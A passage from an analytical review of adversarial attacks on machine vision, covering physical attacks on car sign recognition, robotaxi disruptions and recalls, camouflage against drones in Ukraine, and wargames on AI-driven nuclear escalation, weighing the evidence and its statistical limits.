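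The average F1 for finding the patches was 0.68, compared with 0.55 for finding the vehicles without patches, so most patches were easier to find than the vehicles they were meant to hide. But the detector scored only 0.13 and 0.12 on two patches that looked very different from the ten in its training set. It averaged about 0.73 on the other 12 unfamiliar patches, close to its 0.75 on the patches it had trained on.

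The patch detector therefore had the same weakness as the vehicle detector it was meant to protect. It recognised new patches that resembled its training examples and mostly missed those that did not. Van Etten asks how large and varied a training library would have to be but does not answer. All the patches were digital, so the scores do not measure how well the method would find faded or muddy printed patches.

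### Road signs and commercial cars

Researchers rarely test products that people can buy. In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. The test involved only one car, so it showed that such an attack was possible but not how common the weakness is.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from leading brands in the US market. They chose three published methods for hiding a sign from a recogniser, all of which had worked in the physical world on recognisers other than those they were designed for. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed each attack on two publicly available substitute recognisers. They then printed the stickers and drove each car past stop signs, speed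 limit signs or both, depending on which signs it could recognise.

This gave 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, car and sign, and the researchers tried each three times. The attack succeeded every time in two combinations and failed every time in the other 28, for an overall success rate of 6.67 percent. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6 percent against unfamiliar academic models.

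Errors in rebuilding the attacks do not seem to explain the difference. The original researchers had not released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the methods and checked them against the models in the original papers. Two of the rebuilt attacks roughly matched their published success rates, and the third did better. The published rates did not predict which attacks would work on the cars. The method with the highest reported rate against unfamiliar models, 89.8 percent, failed in all ten of its combinations, while the one with the lowest, 18.9 percent, worked every time in one of its ten.

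Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, which still read speed limit signs correctly under every attack. The weakness was serious for that car's stop-sign function, and the researchers reported it to the manufacturer. Three runs are too few to measure the success rate of any one combination precisely. At 95 percent confidence, three failures in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63 percent, and three successes with a rate as low as 37 percent. The researchers also drove at only 5 miles an hour, on sunny afternoons.

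Memory may explain part of the gap between academic and commercial results. Wang and colleagues showed signs to the stationary cars for one to three seconds, removed them, and waited up to a minute before driving on. Three of the four cars still had the sign and its position stored. A single detection during the approach can therefore make a fake sign succeed or an attempt to hide a real one fail.

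Suppose that an approach contains m stretches of road, each long enough for the car to detect and remember a sign, and that an attack succeeds in each with probability f. If the stretches are independent, the chances of success over the whole approach are:

hiding a real sign: fᵐ

faking a sign: 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

The table shows the results when f is 50 percent.

| Stretches of road | Hiding a real sign | Faking a sign |
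|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 3% | 97% |

Using their own measurements from printed signs, Wang and colleagues estimated that memory would reduce the average success rate of the three hiding attacks on unfamiliar academic models from 39.1 to 12.6 percent, but they estimated a 64.2 percent success rate on such models for a method of faking signs. They tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so the 6.67 percent figure does not measure how easily someone could make those cars detect a sign that was not there.

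Besides memory, differences between the cars' recognition models must matter, though the researchers could not inspect those models. The car that twice failed to see a stop sign did remember signs, and the one car without this memory resisted all six attacks.

The two successful attacks also provide a rough check on RAND's assumption about video frames. At 5 miles an hour, a car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres, during which a camera running at 20 frames a second records about 270 frames. If a sticker worked in 99 percent of frames, independently, and one detection were enough for the car to remember the sign, the sticker would work throughout the approach only about 7 percent of the time. It would work on three approaches in a row about once in 3,000 attempts, yet both stickers did. Either they worked in far more than 99 percent of frames, the car needed several detections to register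 a sign, or results were strongly correlated between frames. In any of these cases, a high success rate per frame helps the attacker more than the 3.3-second calculation suggests.

*FlyTrap* (2025) attacked three consumer drones that use cameras to follow a person. The attack deceived all three and made two of them crash without access to their software, which shows that attackers do not always need inside knowledge. The drones started between about 2 and 12 metres from the target, where a pattern covers many pixels, so the result is consistent with patterns losing their effect at greater heights.

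### Demonstrations in 2026

Several public demonstrations in 2026 attracted wide attention, but none included a success rate measured under controlled conditions. In August, security researcher Bill Swearingen drove a patterned car past a commercial licence-plate camera at the Def Con conference. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) quotes him as saying "We proved it was effective." After video of the tests came out, Carscoops (2026) reported that the camera still detected the car in its first wrapping. A later version, which covered more of the car, only narrowly avoided detection.

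*This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (Koebler, 2026) describes a shirt by the artist Simon Weckert that made a detector's bounding box disappear whenever the reporter held it up. The detector was a public YOLO model running on Weckert's own camera. Weckert designed the shirt in response to police cameras in Berlin, but he could not say whether it would work on them because the police do not disclose their software.

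These reports are good evidence that a particular system failed on a particular occasion, but they do not show how often it would fail in other light or at other distances, or whether a plain wrap or ordinary shirt held in the same place would have had a similar effect. Swearingen's patterns also came from a search involving about 31 million tests, and a search that large will find some patterns that succeed for reasons specific to the test.

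### Whether simpler means work better

Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that an attacker with a real goal would often choose a simpler method than calculating a pattern, such as knocking over a stop sign. They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Some defences make this easier because they lower accuracy on ordinary images.

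They also tested a crude attack on a network that read handwritten digits and used the defence of Mądry and colleagues, then the strongest known for such images. They drew one line across each digit at a random angle. Half the time, they found an error within six attempts, and the attack required no knowledge of the network. The defence covered only small changes to each pixel, so this attack was outside its scope.

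RAND's results mostly support this argument. Besides the image tests, the researchers tried to disguise voices from software that identified speakers with 82 percent accuracy. A calculated attack reduced this to 70 percent. Three crude changes to the recordings, such as adding static, reduced it to 75, 56 and 32 percent, so two of the three were more effective than the calculated attack. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the calculated attack had been designed against transcription software. The recordings it altered were also much harder to distinguish from ordinary ones, which would matter to someone who wanted to hide the tampering.

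The researchers found that an opponent able to transmit false radar signals could deceive human analysts as well as software, and so would have little reason to target the software alone. Gilmer and colleagues similarly argue that someone who has to get past both a face-recognition camera and a guard would prefer a disguise that works on both.

The evidence from camera images is more divided. In Woo and Lee's digital test, random patches did a lot of damage, but optimised ones did much more. In Shrestha and colleagues' tests, optimising the pattern added almost nothing against detectors. Both studies compared one patch with another. The RAND researchers say cheaper and more effective techniques than adversarial patches often exist, but they did not test the Jeep under a net or in ordinary camouflage paint.

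In the commercial sign tests, the stickers worked on one car, whereas knocking over the stop sign would have worked on all of them. A calculated attack might still be worthwhile when the attacker wants to avoid notice. Human drivers may report a missing sign, but a sticker can hide the sign from certain cars while leaving it readable to people. Gilmer and colleagues' argument is strongest where the attacker does not care who notices. An army that paints its trucks in bright stripes is in that position, but none of these trials measured how well plain painted stripes hide a truck.

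## Observations of systems in use, on roads and in war

Researchers can repeat an outdoor trial, such as RAND's test with a Jeep, under conditions they choose, but nobody controls the conditions of an accident, a protest or a drone strike. Outsiders usually learn only part of what the software did in these events. Records are better for roads than for war because accident investigators can examine a car's stored data and US rules require companies to report safety defects.

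### The Uber collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Nobody had tried to deceive the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the software labelled the woman as the car approached her at about 44 miles an hour.

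| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None predicted; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
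| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car had a laser scanner, eight radars and eleven cameras, and the software combined their data to label each object. It predicted each object's path from its past positions and from how objects with that label usually move. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the past positions. It needed at least two positions from different times to estimate a speed, so after most changes it treated the woman as stationary. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

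The software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had limited its braking to 7 metres per second squared, and braking could increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. From 20 metres per second (about 45 miles an hour), a car braking within those limits needs about 42 metres to stop, which it would cover in 2.1 seconds without braking. The sensors had first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction within about 3.5 seconds of that detection would have let the car stop in time.

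To prevent needless emergency stops, Uber had programmed the software to suppress braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the employee took over. This delay used up most of the remaining time. The employee was looking down, towards where she kept her phone, until about a second before impact. When the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at about 39 miles an hour.

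The safety board named the employee's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor, so faulty recognition was only part of the failure. The system may have kept changing its label because a person pushing a bicycle looks unlike most pedestrians and most cyclists, but the recorded data do not prove this. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, but that experience did not prepare them for an unusual event there.

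The changes of label did more harm than any single wrong label. "Bicycle" reasonably describes someone pushing one, and even under a wrong label, a continuous record of the woman's positions would have shown her moving towards the car's lane. In simulations, Sadeghi and colleagues also found errors that looked minor on standard measures but made a car's planning software fail.

Uber's modified Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. After the collision, Uber kept the Volvo system running alongside its own software. It also changed the software to retain an object's past positions when its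 label changes, and to brake hard even when a collision is unavoidable.

### Traffic cones and driverless taxis

In the summer of 2023, a group called Safe Street Rebel found that it could stop Waymo and Cruise driverless taxis in San Francisco by placing a traffic cone on the bonnet. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reports that the group posted instructions online in early July, before a state hearing on whether the taxis could carry passengers at all hours. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023) describes dozens of cases over a few months. The state commission still voted 3 to 1 in the companies' favour.

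Neither Waymo nor Cruise answered questions about why a cone stops their cars. Mission Local attributes the stops to the cars treating cones as signs of an emergency. Ziwen Wan, who studied open-source driving software at the University of California, Irvine, told KQED that developers make such software very conservative because safety violations are so serious, and that a car may therefore stay stopped when it is safe to drive. Wan's research did not cover Waymo's or Cruise's software. The stops may have come from a camera model that recognised the cone, a rule about cones, or another sensor that registered an obstruction, so they are not clear evidence of a vision failure.

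Stopping was also a sensible response to a cone on the bonnet. A human driver would stop too, but would then get out and remove it. An empty taxi cannot, and KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* (2023) reports that the cars stayed put until a technician came to reset them. The activists exploited the lack of a quick way to recover from a cautious decision. In NIST's terms, they attacked the system's availability rather than its accuracy.

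Cruise told Taylor that the cones had little effect on its fleet. This is plausible, because each cone stopped only one car. Waymo was running about 100 cars in the city at a time and Cruise up to 300 at night. If 400 cars each work ten hours a night and ten cones each stop one car for an hour, the companies lose 10 of 4,000 working hours, or 0.25 percent. The calculation leaves out the harm to everyone stuck behind a stopped car.

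Even when nobody had interfered with them, the driverless cars sometimes got in the way of rescue operations. The city's police and fire departments counted 55 such cases in six months, including cars blocking a fire station's driveway or driving over hoses.

### Incidents of 2025 and 2026

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights and disrupted mobile phone networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that many of Waymo's roughly 1,000 cars in the city stopped at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo had designed them to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. When a car's software can't determine with confidence how to proceed, the car sends a request to a remote employee, who suggests what to do but does not drive the car.

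Waymo acknowledged that the scale of the power cut had left cars stationary for longer than usual, but did not explain why. Outside experts suspected that the cars had lost contact with the remote staff. A long queue of requests could have had the same effect. If 500 cars sent requests at once and 50 employees each needed a minute per car, the last cars would wait ten minutes, even with a perfect connection. Whatever the cause, the power cut gave many cars the same problem at once, which cones could not do.

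Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon. San Francisco's mayor had phoned the company's chief executive to ask for the cars' removal, and wanted a direct line for future emergencies. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, disputed that the power cut was a rare exception, saying "California loses power all the time."

Companies also withdraw cars to protect them from people. After protesters burned Waymo cars in Los Angeles in 2025, Gazetteer SF reported that Waymo and its competitor Zoox were keeping their cars away from protest areas in San Francisco. The arson had nothing to do with machine vision, but the companies' response again made the cars less available.

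*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes six events in April 2026 in which the company's driverless cars drove past closure signs into construction zones on freeways in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the cars dealt with closures. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. According to the filing, the software had either failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

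Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles by updating their software. The update improves recognition of construction zones and slows a car that may be in one. Waymo began installing it on 16 June, 66 days after the first event in the filing, even though the company owns every affected car, could study its own recordings, and had no opponent changing the cones in the meantime. The May events suggest that fixing one form of a problem does not necessarily fix related ones.

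### Tyres on Russian bombers

Satellite images from August 2023 show tyres laid across the wings and fuselage of a Russian Tu-95 bomber at Engels, an air base about 300 miles (480 kilometres) from Ukraine. Later pictures showed other types of aircraft covered in tyres. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to physically shield the aircraft from drones. Others thought they were meant to confuse missiles that compare sensor images with stored ones. Ukraine had recently begun using missiles with infrared imaging sensors.

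The second explanation gained support in September 2024 from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which directs US forces in the Middle East. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) quotes Moore as saying that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane." The remark supports only the claim that tyres make aircraft hard for many models to recognise, though The War Zone presents it as confirmation of Russia's purpose. In the quoted remark, Moore names no weapon and gives no failure rate, and the tyres could have served both purposes.

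Russia also painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels, apparently to draw missiles away from the real ones by causing false detections. The tyres may have been meant to prevent the real bombers from being detected.

### The striped trucks

The earliest reports of striped trucks date from the end of May 2026, including one from 30 May cited by UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes photographs of two makes of heavy truck, Ural and KAMAZ. Some have broad, fairly straight stripes and others have a swirling, leaf-like pattern. White paint covers most of the outside, including the wheels and tyres, over dark green and possibly some black. The photographs show that several such trucks existed, but not how many there were, who ordered the paint, or whether a drone ever flew over one.

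Russian trucks in Ukraine have been painted with zebra stripes, very likely to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), reposted from France 24, quotes a Russian military blogger who described the paint as an attempt to do this. James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare expert at Cornell University, considered that purpose almost certain. The pattern resembles the "dazzle" paint that Britain introduced for ships in 1917, which made it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's speed and direction.

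People on both sides doubted that the paint would work. One of the Russian bloggers thought it unlikely to have any effect on modern algorithms, but added that only use in combat would show whether it did. On 3 June, Mykola Kolesnyk, the commander of a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that the paint would not prevent strikes in any way, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). Kolesnyk gave no figures and had an obvious interest in discouraging the practice.

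Kolesnyk's claim is compatible with Humphreys's comment to RFE/RL that the paint may be more effective than many people realise, because Humphreys was talking about whether software recognises the truck and Kolesnyk about whether a drone hits it. A human operator could still notice a truck that the software misses. RNL noted in July that human operators still flew the drones remotely, and a spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian organisation that develops military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike.

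No published figures show how often any drone's software detects striped trucks, or how often it would have detected the same trucks without stripes. Counting destroyed trucks would not be enough to determine these rates. If drones destroyed 10 of 100 plain trucks and 2 of 40 striped ones, the striped trucks would have been half as likely to be lost, but perhaps only because drivers used them on safer roads. A useful comparison would need plain and striped trucks on the same roads at the same times, and records of what the software reported.

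### New paint, new training, new paint

Humphreys expects any particular paint scheme to work only briefly. The defender collects thousands of images of trucks with the new paint and retrains the model, the opponent changes the paint, and "the cycle starts again," he told RFE/RL. The swirling pattern may be an early sign of this cycle, but it appeared within days of the stripes, so Russian crews could have been trying several designs at once without knowing whether anyone had retrained a model.

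Moore had described the same problem two years earlier, using the tyres as an example. If retraining takes six months and the opponent puts something else on the wings the next day, Moore said, the military spends "inordinate amounts of time on computer vision with very little to gain." Moore proposed letting the people who use a model label new images themselves and have it retrained on them, without waiting for a distant development team.

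The timing may favour the defender more than Moore's example suggests. The defender can send one retrained model to every drone, but the opponent has to repaint every truck. At ten hours per truck, repainting 1,000 trucks takes 10,000 hours of work, and any truck still in the old paint is easy to recognise. The defender may also not need to wait for thousands of photographs because, as Newdick points out, developers can train models quickly on digitally created scenes.

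How long the cycle could continue depends on whether training on one pattern helps with the next. Van Etten's patch detector mostly missed new patches unless they resembled those it had trained on. If the same is true of painted trucks, each new scheme would have to differ from all the earlier ones, and the side painting them would gradually run out of easy options. Newdick considers it unclear how hard an endless supply of patterns would be to overcome. Neither army has published evidence on this.

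Newdick suggests that retraining could also teach a drone to hunt for the stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. An opponent who suspected that drones had learned this would have to stop using the pattern, even if none had.

### Human observers and heat sensors

People can easily see that a striped truck is a truck, and the stripes make it more conspicuous. Newdick therefore thinks that the paint is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a drone's camera. The protection the paint offers depends on how closely people watch the drone's video.

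Suppose that software flags 90 percent of plain trucks but only 30 percent of striped ones. An operator who is watching notices half of the plain trucks the software misses and 80 percent of the striped trucks it misses, because the stripes stand out. The table shows the share of each kind of truck that the software or the operator finds.

| Share of the video that the operator watches | Plain trucks found | Striped trucks found |
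|---|---|---|
| All of it | 95% | 86% |
| One tenth | 91% | 36% |

Paint that defeats the software most of the time makes only a small difference to the outcome if the operator is attentive, but a much larger one if the operator has to divide attention among many drones. RFE/RL reports that some drones now fly themselves to a target after an operator selects it, which could let one person supervise several. Stripes that achieve little today could therefore become more useful as armies rely more on software.

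Heat sensors also limit the stripes' usefulness, because they respond to warm engines and bodies instead of visible patterns. Branka Marijan of the Canadian research organisation Project Ploughshares told France 24 that the stripes would offer very little protection from a drone that relied mainly on a heat sensor. Nick Reynolds, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, said that much depends on how a drone combines its heat sensor with its ordinary camera.

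### Marines and a test robot

Unusual behaviour can make people hard for a machine-vision system to recognise. In *Four Battlegrounds*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a test by DARPA, the US military research agency, of a system it was developing to detect people approaching a squad of soldiers. For six days, a squad of US Marines walked around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to touch it without being detected. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* summarises the story.

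Phil Root, a DARPA official, told Scharre that all eight Marines avoided detection. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one stripped a fir tree and walked holding it in front of him. The system had learned to recognise people walking, and none of these Marines looked like that. They found their methods within a day and did no calculations.

This evidence is anecdotal. If the eight attempts had been independent, eight successes would rule out a true success rate below 69 percent with 95 percent confidence, but some of the Marines worked in pairs and all of them faced the same system on the same day. The account also lacks a comparison with Marines walking up to the robot normally, so nobody can tell how much of their success was due to the disguises. The training set, six days of one squad walking about, was very narrow, and Scharre himself warned in 2023 that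 the result did not reflect what AI could do by then.

### The danger to civilians

Training a model to accept a wider range of appearances can help it detect more disguised vehicles, but it may then flag more civilian vehicles too. Marijan, quoted in Modern Ghana, warns that a model trained too aggressively on one pattern may react to similar things, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building.

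The danger is greater when an army disguises its trucks as civilian ones. The Insider's *First evidence emerges of Russia transporting fuel to Crimea using military trucks* describes a photograph from 8 June 2026 that appears to show a military Ural truck repainted as a civilian dump truck but still carrying black military number plates. The Telegram channel that published it said the driver wore civilian clothes. Ruslan Leviev, the founder of a Russian investigative group, called the disguise a war crime. International humanitarian law requires armies to distinguish clearly between military and civilian objects.

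A week later, a partisan group in Russian-occupied territory reported that Russian troops near Henichesk were repainting military vehicles blue, white and red and looking for civilian number plates (Litnarovych, 2026, *Russian Forces Disguise Military Vehicles as Civilian Trucks Near Crimea Supply Routes*). The group opposes the occupation and gave no count of the vehicles, so the extent of the practice is uncertain.

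Most trucks on a shared road are civilian, so a small rise in the false-alarm rate can outweigh the benefit of finding more military trucks. Suppose 1,000 civilian and 50 military trucks use a road each day, and 20 of the military trucks are disguised as civilian. A narrowly trained model flags 27 of the 30 undisguised military trucks, none of the disguised ones, and 1 percent of the civilian trucks. A broader model also flags 14 of the disguised trucks, but its false-alarm rate rises to 15 percent.

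| Model | Military trucks flagged | Civilian trucks flagged | Share of flagged trucks that are civilian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 27 | 10 | 27% |
| Broad | 41 | 150 | 79% |

The broader model flags ten more civilian trucks for each additional military one. These rates are invented, and a better model would have a lower false-alarm rate. But if a disguised truck looks exactly like a civilian one, the model can only flag both or neither, however much it trains on ordinary pictures.

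Human approval of each strike protects civilians better in some of these cases than others. If the software mistakes a patterned delivery van for a striped army truck, a person looking at the picture will probably notice. But a military truck disguised as a dump truck may deceive the person as well as the software, and after a few such cases the person may start to suspect real dump trucks. The reviewer in the example also has to check 191 trucks a day instead of 37, which leaves less time for each.

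The suspicion can also fall on cars. Another video from June 2026 shows people who appear to be civilians carrying about a tonne of petrol in two passenger cars. Leviev told The Insider that videos like this could provoke drone strikes on any civilian car in the area. A mistaken strike on civilians could widen a conflict.

### Why public evidence is one-sided

Public evidence from a war is a poor sample of what happens. Drone operators may never learn which trucks their software missed, and the trucks' crews cannot be sure that the paint saved them. Armies that learn what works have good reason to keep it secret. Moore called the tyres an "unclassified example", which suggests that the US military knows of others it does not discuss.

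Videos of strikes have the opposite bias, because they show only the trucks that drones found. Suppose 200 striped trucks pass under drones and the paint hides 150 of them. The drones hit 20 of the others, and the army publishes ten of the videos. Viewers may conclude that the paint is useless, although it hid three quarters of the trucks, because the same ten videos could have appeared if it had hidden none.

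Reports from the 2023 protests have the opposite bias, toward successes, because activists had more reason to post footage of cars that stopped than of failed attempts. The reports therefore show that coning often worked, but not what share of attempts succeeded. Waymo's list of construction-zone events is probably more complete, because the company owns all the cars and had to report the defect to a regulator.

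An army could count its software's misses more accurately than any outsider by having people search old drone footage for striped trucks and check how many the software failed to flag at the time. Ukraine may already have done this, but if it published the result, Russia would learn whether to keep painting its trucks. The Brave1 spokesperson told RFE/RL that Russian forces were continuously testing new camouflage and that Ukraine was continuously adapting, but had "no comment on the specifics."

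## Wargames and strategic studies of escalation

A deceived vision system can mislead a government as well as an army. This is most dangerous in a conflict between nuclear-armed states. There is no well-documented case of such a deception widening a war. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that armies have only begun to add AI to their nuclear systems, so it is too early to measure the effect. Researchers therefore rely on wargames, expert workshops and argument, and hardly any of this work is specifically about machine vision.

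### Three kinds of escalation

Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI distinguish three kinds of escalation in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025). Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it. It is inadvertent when a state escalates a conflict without expecting to, probably by crossing a rival's threshold. It is accidental when it results from mistaken or unauthorised actions. The definitions concern escalation to the use of nuclear weapons, but they also fit smaller steps.

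A false alarm can lead to deliberate escalation, because leaders may choose to strike back at an attack that software has wrongly detected. SIPRI notes that a state expecting an imminent nuclear attack may decide that its best option is to strike the opponent's nuclear forces first. According to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), experts at a RAND workshop similarly feared that commanders might launch strikes on the advice of AI assistants that had received wrong information.

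A missed warning leaves leaders less time to respond. If disguised vehicles let an invading force assemble unnoticed, the defender may discover the invasion only when it is already losing, and might then use nuclear weapons to stop it. The defender would escalate deliberately, but the invader, who had expected a short conventional war, would have caused that escalation inadvertently.

Accidental escalation could begin with a strike on the wrong target. If a drone's software labels a bus carrying another country's military advisers as an army truck and the drone strikes it, that country may enter the war, although nobody decided to attack that country.

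In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Kunertova (2026) warns that failures of complex AI systems are hard to distinguish from foreign interference. If software that monitors a border suddenly stops reporting vehicles, the cause could be fog, a faulty update or new paint on an opponent's vehicles. A government that misjudges the cause may retaliate for an attack that never happened or leave a real one unanswered.

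The clearest route to inadvertent escalation is interference with sensors that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. US early-warning satellites, for example, detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. An opponent might interfere with them only to protect its conventional missiles, but this would also reduce US warning of a nuclear attack. SIPRI gives the example of a cyberattack on a space system that both forces use, which the target might treat as an attack on its nuclear deterrent. Painted patterns would not blind the early-warning satellites, which detect missile launches mainly by their heat.

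Attacks on such forces do not always lead to nuclear war. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar, according to SIPRI. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drone attacks among the aerospace attacks that could justify using nuclear weapons, but Russia did not respond to those strikes with nuclear weapons.

### What an alarm is worth

Deception changes how much a government should believe an alarm. If an attack is under way in 100 of 10,000 similar situations, a warning system that detects 95 percent of attacks raises 95 correct alarms. If it also raises an alarm in 1 percent of the other 9,900 situations, it produces 99 false alarms, so 95 of its 194 alarms, or 49 percent, are correct. If an opponent's deception raises the false-alarm rate to 10 percent, the system produces 990 false alarms, and only 9 percent of all its alarms are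 correct.

Bayes' theorem gives the same result for any set of rates:

P(attack | alarm) = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the chance of an attack before the alarm, d is the share of attacks that the system detects, and f is the false-alarm rate.

Suppose that the government strikes back only when it thinks an attack is at least 30 percent likely. If it knows that deception has raised the false-alarm rate to 10 percent, it will not strike back after any alarm. This prevents 990 mistaken responses, but it also leaves 95 real attacks unanswered even though the system detected them. If the government does not know about the deception and assumes a rate of 1 percent, it will respond to every alarm and make 990 mistaken responses instead of 99.

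A government that knows its sensors can be deceived is less likely to respond hastily, but an opponent can exploit that restraint. Before a real attack, the opponent could cause false alarms until the government stopped believing them, and it would then not need to hide the attack from the sensors.

The government's prior belief matters as much as the false-alarm rate. The table shows the chance that an alarm is correct when the system detects 95 percent of attacks.

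| Chance of attack before the alarm | False-alarm rate of 1% | False-alarm rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 1% |
| 1% | 49% | 9% |
| 10% | 91% | 51% |

In a crisis, leaders may already think an attack is 10 percent likely. An alarm would then raise their estimate above 50 percent, even if it came from a badly deceived system, so knowing about the deception might not restrain them.

Missed warnings give leaders much less reason for suspicion. If deception cuts the detection rate from 95 to 50 percent, the system misses 50 of every 100 attacks instead of 5. But the chance that an attack is under way when the system gives no warning rises only from 0.05 to 0.5 percent, which is still low enough to reassure them.

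All of these rates are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones well. As Horowitz points out, there is no large dataset on nuclear attacks, so developers would have to train an early-warning model on simulated attacks. A real attack would therefore be an unfamiliar input even if the opponent did not try to deceive the model.

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system, which did not use machine learning, reported an incoming US attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. Doubting an alarm makes sense when an attack seemed very unlikely beforehand, but doing so in 1983 would have been disastrous if the attack had been real.

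### What the wargames tested

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues (RAND, 2020), includes a wargame set in a future East Asia where China, the United States, Japan and South Korea have all deployed large numbers of autonomous systems. An account by Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes the moves but does not give the number of players.

Early in the game, Japan and the United States held a naval exercise with their ships' missile defences set to operate fully autonomously, and China only watched. Later, a Chinese AI system sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the US players. When the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations, sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing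 the first deaths. China attacked the Japanese and US fleets with missiles, and the fleets withdrew out of range. The US players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

RAND concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, misunderstanding seems at least as important. The US players could not understand the purpose of a blockade that a machine had chosen, and China may have considered attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft low-risk because they killed nobody. China left many decisions to machines but had people aboard its submarine, whereas Japan and the United States mostly kept people in charge of decisions and put machines at risk. RAND considers China's combination more dangerous.

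Neither account of the game describes a deceived vision system. The nearest equivalent was a US cyberattack that disconnected a Chinese aircraft carrier from its AI decision-support system. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. The game provides some evidence that people misinterpret machines' decisions, but none about the effects of machine-vision errors.

Schneider, in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, describes a different danger, that attackers will trust a new weapon too much. In one game from the wargaming programme Schneider runs at the Hoover Institution, players were on the brink of nuclear war, with no clear way to defeat the enemy or calm the crisis. They received a cyber weapon that could attack the enemy's nuclear command and communications. Players were told that the extent and duration of its effects were uncertain, but they routinely overestimated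 it, which made first strikes on nuclear arsenals more likely. Those who knew little about nuclear strategy were the most inclined to use the weapon and attack the arsenals.

Schneider's article does not give the number of players or the size of the effect. The game tested a cyber weapon rather than a visual disguise, but its lesson could apply to both. A state that thought it could deceive an enemy's sensors might be tempted to attack first, even if the only evidence that the deception worked came from the laboratory.

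CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes an experiment that the Washington think tank ran in 2023. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They led Green, a nuclear-armed country whose ally had a territorial dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. The organisers randomly assigned players to two groups and gave only one group information about Purple's AI capabilities. Everything else was the same, including Purple's moves, which the organisers had fixed in advance.

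The two groups' choices in the first round did not differ significantly. Both combined military moves with diplomacy and other forms of pressure. CSIS says this contradicts the view that AI inherently causes escalation, but the experiment was too small to support such a broad conclusion. If half of the players in each group would normally choose a particular option, then with about 15 players per group, the groups would have to differ by roughly 36 percentage points for the result to be statistically significant.

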